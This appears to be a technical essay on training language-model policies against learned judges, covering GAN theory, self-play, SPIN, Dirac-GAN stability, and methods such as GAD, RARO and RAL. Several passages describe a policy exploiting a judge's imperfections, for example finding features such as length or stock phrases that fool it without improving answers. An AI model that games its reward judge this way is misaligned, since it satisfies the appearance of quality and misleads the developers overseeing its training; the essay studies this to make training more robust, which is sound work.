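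The actor cannot affect the random choice, so its true expected reward is always 0.5 and it cannot really improve. The critic, however, learns from correlations. Suppose reference explanations of the tides often mention water sloshing in a bath, and the policy's never do. The critic learns that baths predict reward, and the policy starts to mention them. Those answers still earn nothing, because they come from the policy, so the critic soon stops giving credit for baths and settles on some other difference. Pfau and Vinyals trace the adversarial behaviour of GANs to this process, in which each adjustment by the actor makes what the critic last learned out of date.

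A language-model judge that learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers fits this description well. The policy learns only from the judge's scores, and only the judge's training uses the references. The description also fits a judge that learns from pairs. When each pair contains one reference and one answer from the policy, a score of $\log(p/q)$ plus any constant minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. For the three answers about tides, $\log(p/q)$ is −0.47, 1.10 and 0.69, which ranks them in the same order as $D^*$.

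A judge trained on human preferences fits the GAN analogy much less well. A clearer essay is more likely to win a comparison, so the policy can affect the true reward, and an accurate judge helps it do that. The judge's training reduces the judge's errors while the policy's training raises the policy's scores, and these aims conflict only where the judge is wrong. This judge is close to an ordinary critic. Unlike a discriminator's score, its score for an essay also shouldn't depend on how many similar essays the policy has written. Judges that simply follow written instructions are even further from the GAN design because they have no reference distribution.

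### Whether the judge is an opponent

An improving opponent keeps the training signal strong. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain this with the Elo system used to rate chess and Go players. The gap between two players' ratings determines the probability of winning, by the same formula as in the Bradley–Terry model. How much a player can learn from a game depends on how steeply that probability changes with the gap. On a scale where a one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, the slope is 0.25 between equal players. If one player is six points ahead, the slope falls to about 0.0025, because that player wins nearly every game whatever it changes. Training against a copy of itself keeps a player's gap near zero, where the slope is steepest.

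As the policy removes one difference between its answers and the references, a discriminator trained alongside it learns to detect another, and its scores continue to separate the policy's better imitations from its worse ones. In the original zero-sum GAN game, the discriminator is also formally an opponent, since it gains exactly what the generator loses.

But Balduzzi and colleagues exclude GANs from their analysis because the two players have different jobs. They note that putting a discriminator's weights into a generator would be meaningless. A Go program that plays a copy of itself gets a better opponent whenever it improves, but improving a generator doesn't improve the discriminator. The developer has to train the discriminator separately and keep the two networks' progress matched.

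The larger difference is in what decides the result. In Go, the rules decide it, and neither player controls them. In a GAN, the developer's record of which examples are real has the same function. If the discriminator gives a real example a score of 0.1, that is a mistake according to the record, and training corrects it. This control is less direct than in Go, because a Go program learns from the actual result of each game, whereas a generator learns from the discriminator's current scores, including any errors that training hasn't yet corrected.

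Suppose a judge's training labels come from its own earlier scores. It gives a flowery essay 0.9, and after an update it gives the same essay 0.4. Nothing outside the loop makes either score wrong, so nobody can say whether the update was an improvement. Such a judge is more like a referee who makes up the rules during the match than an opponent. Training it to be tougher doesn't solve this, because a judge trained only to keep the policy's reward low would give every answer zero. A discriminator avoids that because its training penalizes it for rejecting real references, and this penalty is possible only because somebody knows which texts are references.

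| Arrangement | What decides whether a result or score is right | What a stable outcome delivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go against a copy | the rules | play that no opponent can beat on average |
| GAN | the record of which examples are real | output that no discriminator can tell from the references |
| Judge trained on human preferences | people's choices between answers | answers that people prefer, as far as the judge has learned their preferences |
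| Judge trained on its own opinions | nothing outside the loop | whatever answers the judge and policy have come to agree on |

Even a real opponent under fixed rules doesn't guarantee progress. Self-play assumes that a player who beats its previous version has also become better in general. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, where a player can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version every time.

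Balduzzi and colleagues give a continuous version called the disc game. Each player is a point in a disc, and it beats any point that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The margin is greatest at a quarter turn, so the best reply to a point on the edge is the edge point a quarter turn clockwise. A player that always trains to beat its latest version moves a quarter turn at each step, winning by the greatest possible margin every time, and returns to where it started after four steps.

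Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a part like Elo, in which each player has a fixed rating, and a cyclic part, like rock-paper-scissors. Few games are purely one or the other. Self-play works well in chess and Go, which Elo ratings describe quite well. The cyclic part is large in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources. In that game, Balduzzi and colleagues got much better results by keeping a population of earlier players and training new ones against a mixture of them.

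A judge that gives each answer a single score ranks answers consistently at any one moment, so if it scores A above B and B above C, it also scores A above C. But retraining can make its preferences cycle over time. For example, it may come to favour brief answers after the policy has grown wordy, thorough answers after the policy has grown terse, and then brief ones again. Each update corrects a real weakness in the policy's latest work, but after many updates the policy may be no better than when it started. Researchers can detect this in a Go program by playing it against its old versions, because the rules haven't changed. Comparing new essays with old ones requires a judge, and the judge has changed too.

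### What each equilibrium delivers

Noam Brown, who built some of the first superhuman poker programs and now works at OpenAI, doesn't expect the success of self-play in Go to carry over easily to language models. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, he says that self-play in a two-player zero-sum game converges to a minimax policy, which won't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. That is clearly what a developer wants in chess and Go, but Brown says that outside two-player zero-sum games it is "not a useful policy anymore". He found this when he worked on Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, where playing well meant understanding the other players and adapting to them.

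Brown's example for language models is a pair in which one model sets mathematics problems and the other solves them. The setter can win by asking for products of 30-digit numbers, which are very hard for the solver, but practising them isn't the kind of progress anyone wanted. Brown acknowledges that this is roughly a two-player zero-sum game, so the problem is what the models compete over, not a lack of competition. In Go, by contrast, winning and playing well are the same, so a policy that no one can beat is a good one.

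A GAN's equilibrium also comes with a minimax guarantee that no discriminator can do better than chance against the generator. Only a generator that reproduces the reference distribution exactly has this guarantee, so the quality of the result depends on the reference answers. The competition determines only how closely the generator matches them.

Self-play can still help language models without a theoretical guarantee. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained models by self-play on a negotiation game and found large gains in both cooperation and competition with people. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained models on zero-sum games against improving copies of themselves, and the gains in reasoning carried over to other tasks. In both cases, the rewards came from the games themselves.

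*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) goes further and trains two models from random weights. A generator writes programs, a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) executes them, and a learner predicts the output one byte at a time. The generator is rewarded for sequences at the edge of the learner's ability, so it has less incentive to produce impossible tasks. It chooses the program, but the machine determines the output, so neither model can change which prediction is correct. Although neither model trained on natural data, the learner's predictions of such data improved steadily with more self-play. This is some evidence against general pessimism about self-play for language models. It is less encouraging for essays, since no machine can execute an essay and return the right score.

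### The imitation ceiling

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, is a GAN-like method that comes as close to self-play as such a method can. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use versions of one language model for both roles. The current version $q_t$ writes answers to prompts that already have reference answers. Training then produces a new version, $q_{t+1}$, which has to separate the references from those answers using the score

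$$\lambda\log\frac{q_{t+1}(y)}{q_t(y)}.$$

In SPIN, an answer scores highly if the new version of the model is more likely to write it than the old version was. The new model can therefore raise a reference answer's score only by becoming more likely to write that answer. It learns to generate by learning to discriminate, and it becomes the opponent in the next round. SPIN needs no separate judge or reinforcement learning, and it avoids the objection that a discriminator's weights would be meaningless in a generator.

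Chen and colleagues prove that this process has a natural stopping point. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the references, nothing distinguishes the two groups, and any attempt to score one above the other raises the average loss or leaves it unchanged. If the distributions still differ, there is some setting of $\lambda$ for which another update lowers the loss. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the reference distribution. Under similar ideal conditions, and with a logistic loss, each round changes the probabilities according to

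$$q_{t+1}(y)\propto q_t(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

The model would match the references in a single round with $\lambda=1$, but it approaches them gradually with $\lambda=2$. In the tides example, the probability of "the moon" falls from 0.80 to 0.67, 0.59 and 0.54 over three rounds, toward a limit of 0.5. The probability of "the wind" rises from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.18 and 0.19, toward a limit of 0.2. The steps get smaller as the model approaches the references, and it never overshoots them.

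The experiments follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model and used 50,000 prompts with reference answers. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and the last two together added about one. They write that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model, and suggest that a changing target might get past it. The shrinking gains don't show that the model had reached the ceiling, because most kinds of training bring diminishing returns. The paper also calls its reference answers human data, but they came from a set of conversations that OpenAI's models had generated, so the ceiling was not a human one.

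If an answer is better than all the references and no reference writer would ever produce it, $p(y)$ is zero, so an ideal discriminator gives it a score of zero. Real discriminators are less strict because they generalize. One that has learned that references tend to be clear and accurate might give an even clearer answer a higher score than any reference. The policy could then learn to write better answers than the references, but only because the discriminator is imperfect, and the same imperfection could lead the discriminator to reward an answer for being even longer than the references.

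How much the ceiling matters depends on where the references come from. A small model that learns from a much stronger one can improve a lot before reaching the ceiling. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to learn from, so it would need experts to write the references. Using many experts raises the ceiling somewhat, because a policy that matched the chemist on chemistry and the lawyer on law would be more capable overall than either. But on any single prompt, the target would still be work that people can already do.

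### Skills that copying would not teach

A good reply is that the theorem limits the policy's answers more than its abilities. Suppose the policy reasons at length before it answers, and the discriminator sees only the answer. Copying a reference teaches the policy to reproduce the result of someone else's reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning requires it to produce an answer of that quality through its own reasoning, and the update strengthens whatever reasoning it used. The policy might learn to check facts or plan an argument, even though the references contain no examples of either, and then use those skills on prompts that have no references.

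DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results in mathematics support this reply. It trained on problems with known answers, so the reward for each problem couldn't go any higher once the model answered correctly. The model still became far better at solving competition problems in general.

Ho and Ermon compared copying and adversarial training more directly on simulated physical tasks. They trained expert policies on the true costs, recorded demonstrations, and gave the same ones to both kinds of learner. Copying tends to fail on long tasks because a small error leads to a situation the expert never encountered, where the copy has no guidance and makes a larger error. On a task with a simulated humanoid body, copying never got above 60% of expert performance, while adversarial training reached the expert's level with every amount of data they tried. Across the harder tasks, adversarial training almost always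 reached at least 70% of expert performance, although copying needed less data on one of them, a reaching task.

As the reply predicts, these policies learned things from the demonstrations that copying had failed to teach. They did about as well as the expert and no better, which is consistent with the ceiling. They needed roughly as much practice as the experts had needed to learn from the true costs, so the discriminator saved no practice compared with having the right reward, but it did replace a reward that the developer might not have.

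SPIN offers a weaker comparison for language. Training the model to copy the references for two more passes over the full dataset that SPIN drew on improved it by at most about one point, compared with 2.66 points from SPIN's first round. The model didn't explore different lines of reasoning in SPIN, so the extra gain presumably came from contrasting the references with its own mistakes.

For open-ended writing, the reply depends on whether learning the skill is the easiest way to satisfy the discriminator. A policy can rarely guess the answer to a hard mathematics problem, so it has to learn to solve it. But an essay might pass as a reference if it has the right tone, length and structure, and a policy can learn those without learning to argue. The discriminator has to detect missing reasoning, which is difficult in exactly the subjects where developers lack a verifier.

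The reward can also discourage a skill the policy has already learned. If the references share a mistaken premise and the policy corrects it, the discriminator can more easily distinguish the policy's answer from the references, so the answer receives a lower reward. One could measure the balance of these effects by training two policies on the same references, one by copying and the other against a discriminator, and then testing both on new problems that a verifier can check.

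## Why the two can circle without settling, and how training is steadied

An equilibrium helps a developer only if training reaches it. In a GAN, every update to one network changes the other's task, so the two can keep changing in response to each other indefinitely, even when they start close to an equilibrium. GAN researchers spent years on this problem, and most of the methods now used to stabilize co-training for language models address some version of it.

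### A GAN with two parameters

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies the problem in the Dirac-GAN, a GAN small enough to solve by hand. The real data consist of a single point, 0, and the generator always produces the point $\theta$. The discriminator gives any point $x$ the score $\psi x$, so its only parameter is the slope $\psi$. The equilibrium is at $\theta=\psi=0$, where the generator produces the real point and the discriminator gives every point the same score.

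For a judge of essays, $\theta$ could be how much longer the policy's essays are than the references, in hundreds of words, and $\psi$ could be how strongly the judge rewards length. A negative $\psi$ means the judge gives shorter essays higher scores.

With the simplest loss, which is linear, the generator tries to raise its own score $\psi\theta$. The discriminator tries to lower it, because the real point always scores zero. If both take a step of size $h$ at the same time, the update is

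$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta_{k+1}\\ \psi_{k+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1 & h\\ -h & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta_k\\ \psi_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are $1\pm ih$. Because they have an imaginary part, each step rotates the pair around the equilibrium. Each step also multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by their size, $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. Squaring and adding the two new values confirms this factor, since the cross terms cancel and leave $(1+h^2)(\theta^2+\psi^2)$.

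The factor is larger than 1 for every step size, so smaller steps only slow the growth. With $h=0.1$ it is $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about half a percent per step, and after 1,000 steps the pair is 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when it started. One circuit takes about 63 steps:

| Step | $\theta$ | $\psi$ | Essays | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | too long | indifferent to length |
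| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | about right | strongly prefers short essays |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 | too short | nearly indifferent |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.26 | about right | strongly prefers long essays |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 | too long | nearly indifferent |

At step 16 the essays reach the right length, but the judge's penalty on long essays has grown over all 16 steps and is now at its largest, so it keeps pushing the policy towards shorter essays. The judge's training data doesn't correct the penalty straight away, because every value of $\psi$ fits the data equally well when the lengths match. The penalty starts to shrink only once the essays are too short.

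Taking turns helps a little. If the discriminator reacts to the generator's new position instead of its old one, the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & h\\ -h & 1-h^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues have size exactly 1 for any step size up to 2. The pair then circles at a nearly constant distance, which varies by less than 3% when $h=0.1$. Extra updates for the discriminator don't help. Mescheder and colleagues show that the eigenvalues depend on the number of discriminator steps per generator step only through the speed of rotation, so five discriminator steps make the pair circle about 2.2 times as fast.

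Another common remedy is to give the two networks different learning rates. Mescheder and colleagues found that this did not help in the Dirac-GAN either. The theory behind the remedy assumes that the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator moves, but in the Dirac-GAN the discriminator has no best slope unless $\theta$ is zero, because a steeper slope always separates the two points further.

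### Adding friction

What does work is to charge the discriminator for having a slope at all. A *gradient penalty* adds a cost of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ to its loss. With simultaneous steps of 0.1 and a penalty weight $\gamma$ of 1, the update matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.1\\ -0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are $0.95\pm0.087i$, with size $\sqrt{0.91}$, or about 0.954. The pair still circles, but the penalty damps the motion as friction damps a swinging pendulum. The distance shrinks by about 4.6% per step and falls to roughly 1% of its starting value within 100 steps.

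*Instance noise* has a similar effect. The developer adds random noise to both real and generated points before passing them to the discriminator. A discriminator with a steep slope then makes confident mistakes, which the original GAN's logistic loss penalizes heavily, and this pushes the slope back towards zero. Noise does not have this effect with the linear loss.

| Dirac-GAN with steps of 0.1 | Long-run change in distance per step |
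| --- | --- |
| Simultaneous steps | +0.5% |
| Alternating steps | none |
| Gradient penalty, weight 1 | −4.6% |
| Gradient penalty, weight 2 | −10% |
| Gradient penalty, weight 10 | −1% |
| Instance noise with variance 1, logistic loss | −2.4% |

At a weight of 2 the rotation disappears, and the pair moves straight toward the equilibrium. At 10 the discriminator is so flat that the generator gets hardly any signal, and progress slows again.

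The noise result also suggests that a judge's preferences are more likely to circle when they concern features that vary little between essays. Length varies a lot, and this variation damps the circling as added noise would, because a judge that relied heavily on length would often be confidently wrong. A feature such as a stock opening sentence hardly varies, so it gets little of this damping.

Mescheder and colleagues extend the result for gradient penalties to general GANs under three main assumptions. The generator must be able to reproduce the real data exactly, the discriminator must be able to detect any deviation from that data, and training must start close enough to the equilibrium. The last assumption makes the guarantee local. A generator and discriminator that start near the equilibrium will settle there if the learning rates are small, but the result doesn't establish that training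 from elsewhere will ever come near it.

### Collapse at scale and a modern baseline

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) found that GANs that were stable at one size became unstable at a larger one. The paper's model, BigGAN, generated images of the kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Increasing the batch size eightfold raised the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality, by 46%. But training at the largest batch size collapsed after 732,000 steps, while models with smaller batches had trained for a million steps without trouble. A version with about twice as many parameters collapsed after roughly 295,000 steps, and later, better versions lasted between 150,000 and 185,000. The researchers reported results from checkpoints saved just before each collapse.

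Brock and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse in both networks. In a few of the generator's layers, the largest singular value, which measures how much a layer can stretch its input, grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Holding these values down did not prevent the collapse. A gradient penalty on the discriminator did, but at the usual weight of 10 it cut the Inception Score by 45%. The lowest weight that prevented sudden collapse was 1, which still lowered the score by 20%. They concluded that the instability comes from the interaction of the two networks, and that it was better to accept the collapse and stop training early.

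They also found that the discriminator had memorized its training images. It classified more than 98% of them correctly, but on real images it hadn't seen, its accuracy was 50 to 55%, no better than guessing. Discriminators like this had nevertheless trained the best ImageNet GANs of their time. So a discriminator can provide a useful training signal even if it can't recognize a new real example, and its accuracy on its training data is a poor measure of what it has learned.

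In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue that GANs no longer need to be so hard to train. Their discriminator is *relativistic*, meaning its loss depends on the difference between its scores for a generated image and a real one. With the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. They add gradient penalties on real and generated images, remove many tricks from StyleGAN2, and update its network design. On a set of face photographs, their model reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. This distance measures how far the generated images as a group are from the real ones, so lower is better.

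Huang and colleagues prove that their loss converges with either one of the two penalties, but again only when training starts near the equilibrium. The evidence that their GAN trains well from a distant start is experimental. On a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, training with only the penalty on real images diverged early with every penalty weight they tried from 0.1 to 100. The generator's first images look nothing like the real ones, so a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator's slope around the generated ones. Training became stable when they added the second penalty, on generated images.

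### From pixels to sampled answers

Three recent methods train language models against discriminators. In GAD, the policy learns to imitate GPT-5-Chat. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization (RARO), in which one model acts as both policy and judge, and the judge compares the policy's answer with a reference. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) introduces reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), in which the judge is a separate model. It evaluates one answer at a time, and its estimate of the probability that the answer is a reference is the policy's reward.

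Much of the convergence theory for generative adversarial networks doesn't apply to training a policy and its judge together. A gradient penalty limits how fast the judge's score changes with small changes to the input, but text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The policy also learns only from the scores of the answers it samples.

The KL penalty can damp the circling from the policy's side. In the Dirac-GAN, a pull of weight 1 towards the generator's starting point shrinks the distance by the same 4.6% per step. The generator still ends at the real point, because the discriminator keeps just enough slope to cancel the pull. The weights used in practice are small, at 0.001 in GAD and RARO and between 0.005 and 0.05 in RAL. Penalties this small probably add little damping, though weights in the Dirac-GAN and in a language model are not directly comparable.

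GRPO creates a further difficulty because the theory relies on the generator slowing down as the discriminator's slope flattens. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so if a judge scored only length, the policy would move just as fast under a weak preference as under a strong one, and flattening the judge would not stop it. Real scores also vary for other reasons, which weakens this effect. GAD and RAL use standard GRPO. Cai and colleagues removed the division from RARO because they found that it introduced bias. As a result, nearly equal rewards produce only small updates.

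The theory also assumes exact averages over all possible outputs, whereas GRPO works from a handful of samples per prompt. And the theory assumes the generator can match the real data exactly, which is realistic when each prompt has one correct answer but much less so for essays.

### Keeping the two evenly matched

In GAD's joint warm-up, the policy learns to copy GPT-5-Chat's answers while the discriminator trains alongside it, so that neither starts out far ahead. GAD's developers tested what each half of the warm-up contributes by removing one at a time for a 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o scored the answers:

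| Training | Main test set | Other test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the policy's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, adversarial training did no better than copying. The discriminator starts from the policy's own weights with a new output for the score, so without a warm-up it first gives nearly arbitrary rewards to a policy that is fairly good. Removing the policy's warm-up hurt less, especially on the other test sets. GAD's developers attribute that drop in performance to the policy being so far from GPT-5-Chat that the discriminator could tell their responses apart too easily.

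They also report that the Bradley–Terry loss made the discriminator's training more stable than classifying each answer on its own did, and that it scored a point higher with a 3-billion-parameter policy. This agrees with the case for relativistic losses in image GANs.

The evidence on how large the judge should be is mixed. In GAD, judges larger than the policy gave slightly worse results, and its developers conclude that the two should be evenly matched. In RAL, larger judges consistently gave better results, even when the judge had 32 billion parameters and the policy only 1.7 billion. The two differ in both tasks and methods, and one possible reason for the conflicting results is that RAL has a way to hold back a strong judge.

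Bou and colleagues intend RAL's *update gate* to stop the judge from becoming too strong too quickly. After a warm-up period, RAL skips the judge's update whenever the judge's recent accuracy on current answers and references is above a threshold, which was 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. To keep the judge from falling too far behind, RAL skips at most 20 or 50 updates in a row.

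In the Dirac-GAN, a simplified gate also stops the circling. Suppose the discriminator updates only when it fails to score the real point above the generated one. Starting from $\theta=1$ and $\psi=0$ with steps of 0.1, the discriminator takes one small step and then stops updating, because it now scores the real point higher. The generator follows this gentle slope towards the real point and overshoots slightly, and the discriminator makes another small correction. Without the gate, the discriminator would keep strengthening its preference throughout the generator's approach, and that preference would be wrong when the generator arrived. After about 540 steps with the gate, the distance is less than 0.3% of its starting value, whereas without the gate it would have grown about fifteenfold.

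A real judge relies on many features, but the gate measures only its overall accuracy. If the judge is accurate because it recognizes the policy's stock phrases, the gate would leave a mistaken preference about length uncorrected until the next forced update.

### Remembering old tricks and smoothing the reward

A judge trained only on the policy's latest answers can forget what it learned from earlier ones, and the policy can then return to an old trick that works again. To help prevent this, a *replay buffer* stores old answers to mix into the judge's training. In RARO, half of the judge's comparisons come from a buffer of all the policy's past answers. In the largest RAL experiment, a third of each judge batch comes from a buffer covering the policy's last 500 batches.

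Cai and colleagues tested RARO without the buffer. After about 300 steps, the judge's own reward began to swing widely, which suggests that the policy was cycling through patterns that each fooled the judge for a while. Eventually the judge stopped making distinctions at all, and learning ended.

Replay helps only a judge flexible enough to learn that the references lie between the too-long and too-short essays. Once it has learned this, it rewards neither mistake. Replay would not help the Dirac-GAN's discriminator, because a single slope cannot mark both kinds of essay as generated.

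The same RAL experiment keeps two copies of the judge. One trains on new data, and the other, which supplies the rewards, is a running average of the first over roughly its last 200 versions. Averaging smooths out sudden changes in the reward, but it also delays the judge's reaction to new behavior by the policy, which makes circling worse. In the Dirac-GAN with simultaneous steps, averaging the discriminator at this rate makes the distance from equilibrium grow by 1.7% per step instead of 0.5%. So averaging should help against noise in the judge's updates, but something else has to prevent the circling. RAL used replay and averaging together, and only in this one experiment, so the results do not show how much either contributed.

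### Letting the judge declare a tie

As the policy improves, a judge that must label each answer as a reference or the policy's work has more trouble telling them apart, and at the equilibrium its labels are no better than chance. In the first version of RARO, the judge gave a verdict instead of a probability, so the policy would then receive random rewards of 0 and 1 and train on noise. Cai and colleagues observed this instability and changed the judge to compare the policy's answer with the reference, with the option of calling a tie.

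The judge earns 1 for identifying the reference, 0 for picking the policy's answer and, on the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie. It therefore does best to call a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the reference. The policy earns 1 when the judge mistakes its answer for the reference, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. If every comparison is a tie, all answers earn 0.6, the advantages are zero and the policy stops changing. This gives the game the resting point that the Dirac-GAN lacks, because a judge that finds no real difference now earns more by calling a tie than by guessing.

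Cai and colleagues removed RARO's components one at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems:

| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full RARO | 41.3% | ties settle at about 70% of verdicts |
| Separate models for policy and judge | 39.4% | no distinct failure reported |
| No ties | 38.6% | no distinct failure reported |
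| Judge sees one answer at a time | 36.9% | the policy's reward varies widely |
| Judge gives its verdict without reasoning first | 35.9% | the judge always calls a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | wide swings, then collapse |

The paper describes the tie option as crucial, but this table supports that only modestly. With 635 test problems, each accuracy has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the 2.7-point gain from ties could be due to chance. The evidence for the replay buffer is stronger, because removing it lowered accuracy by about six points and caused a visible collapse.

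Ties also carry a risk. A judge that can't tell two answers apart gets more reward for calling a tie than for guessing, whether the answers are equal or the judge is too weak to see the difference. The judge without reasoning called every pair a tie, and the policy learned nothing from it. This failure looks the same as success in the rewards, and can be detected from accuracy only because DeepMath has known answers.

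### Progress or circling in RAL's grant abstracts

The largest RAL experiment shows the policy and judge reacting to each other over a long run. A 32-billion-parameter policy wrote abstracts for research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, given their titles. A 235-billion-parameter judge learned to tell these abstracts from the real ones. Its accuracy on the policy's current work repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed work stayed high.

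Bou and colleagues think this is consistent with a curriculum that keeps moving forward. The policy finds a feature that fools the judge, the judge is trained until that feature no longer fools it, and the policy has to find another. They note that the policy kept using the older features after these had stopped fooling the judge, whereas in circling it would drop each feature and later return to it.

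The replay accuracy supports the same conclusion. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator is right about only half of the points on any full circuit, because each slope is wrong for the points on one side. If the RAL policy was returning to old tricks because the judge had forgotten them, the judge should have done badly on some of the replayed abstracts.

High accuracy on old training data can come from memorization, as it did for the BigGAN discriminator. But RAL draws only 512 old abstracts per judge update from a window of 512,000, so each abstract is redrawn at most 0.5 times on average before it leaves the window. The judge therefore probably recognizes kinds of abstract and not just individual ones. A more serious limit is that the window holds only the last 500 batches, so the replay accuracy would reveal a short cycle but could miss one that took 1,000 steps.

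A policy that learns new tricks also doesn't necessarily write better abstracts. Five language models that took no part in the training were asked to pick out the generated abstract from a pair, and the share of pairs in which they failed rose from at most 4% to about 35%. This is some evidence that the policy did more than circle, since circling would have returned the share to its starting level. The rise was uneven, though, and Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the run had stability problems. The test measures how closely the abstracts resemble real ones, and a convincing abstract can still describe a poor project.

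Saved copies of the policy and judge could help show whether the policy is improving or only circling, much as a Go program can be tested against its earlier versions. A policy whose outputs have moved closer to the references should fool earlier judges as well as the current one, while a policy that has only found a new way to exploit the current judge might fail against an older one.

Whether the policy and judge settle also depends on the task. When RAL trained a policy to multiply four-digit numbers, the judge's accuracy approached 50%, as expected at the GAN equilibrium. RARO was stable on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, but when the policy wrote poetry, the rewards of both policy and judge oscillated. Scores on separate validation prompts also oscillated, though they rose overall. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the oscillation was harmful or reflected the several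 styles in which a poem can be good.

Once a policy can multiply, its answers are identical to the reference answers, and the judge can't tell them apart. But two abstracts for the same grant always differ somewhere, and a strong judge can keep finding differences that no longer matter to a reader. A developer who trains a policy to write therefore can't wait for the judge's accuracy to settle at one half, and has to decide when to stop using some measure that doesn't depend on the judge.

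## How the policy's output narrows to a few answers

A policy can also fail by repeating the same few answers. GAN researchers call this *mode collapse*, where a mode is one of the distinct kinds of example in the data. A generator trained on handwritten digits, for example, might draw convincing ones and sevens but never a four. Each output can look fine, so a developer who inspects them one at a time may not notice the problem.

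### Collapse as a best response

Against a frozen judge, the policy in the tides example does best by always answering "the moon and the sun". This raises its average reward from 0.45 to 0.75, but its output then matches the references less closely. The quantity $V$, which would be −1.39 for a perfect match, rises from −1.28 to −0.70.

Suppose the developer now retrains the judge until it is optimal again, and repeats this each time the policy switches to a new answer:

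| What the policy answers | Score of "the moon" | Score of "the moon and the sun" | Score of "the wind" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original mixture | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Always "the moon and the sun" | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Always "the moon" | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "the wind" | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

Once the policy gives only one answer, the other two appear only among the references, so the judge gives them a score of 1. The policy then scores highest by switching to one of them, and after the judge's next retraining it scores highest by switching again. It never gives the mixture of answers that the references contain.

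Real training takes small steps instead of complete jumps. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each generator step as a partial collapse towards the point that the discriminator scores highest. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the policy approaches the reference distribution if the judge catches up fully after every tiny step. But when the policy moves a long way before the judge catches up, the process may not settle. When Metz and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN on data in eight clusters arranged in a ring, the generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time.

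A language model trained with GRPO can also get stuck, because it learns nothing from a group of identical answers. The retrained judge would give "the moon" full marks, but the policy never tries it. If the policy still gives some other answer 1% of the time, a group of sixteen has about a 15% chance of containing one. A single different answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, so the policy can leave its old answer quite abruptly.

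A KL penalty softens the jump. If the policy trains to its optimum against a fixed judge, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from its original probabilities $q_0$, it ends at

$$q(y)\propto q_0(y)\,e^{D(y)/\beta}.$$

For the original judge in the tides example, this gives:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | "The moon" | "The moon and the sun" | "The wind" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
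| 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

At a weight of 0.1, the policy keeps all three answers at first, but after the judge's next retraining it swings back to answering "the moon" more than 99% of the time. At 0.4, the swings die out, and the policy settles at probabilities of 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14 for the three answers. The penalty prevents collapse, but it also keeps the policy much closer to its starting point than to the references. These weights don't carry over directly to GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the same penalty weaker when the judge's scores are close together.

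### Judges that see several answers

A judge that sees one answer at a time cannot detect that the policy has given the same answer fifteen times. Retraining lowers the score of an overused answer, but by the same amount for every copy. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, point out that when the discriminator scores each output separately, nothing makes the generator's outputs differ from one another. They all move toward the point the discriminator currently rates most realistic. After they collapse to that point, the discriminator learns to reject it, and the outputs move together to another.

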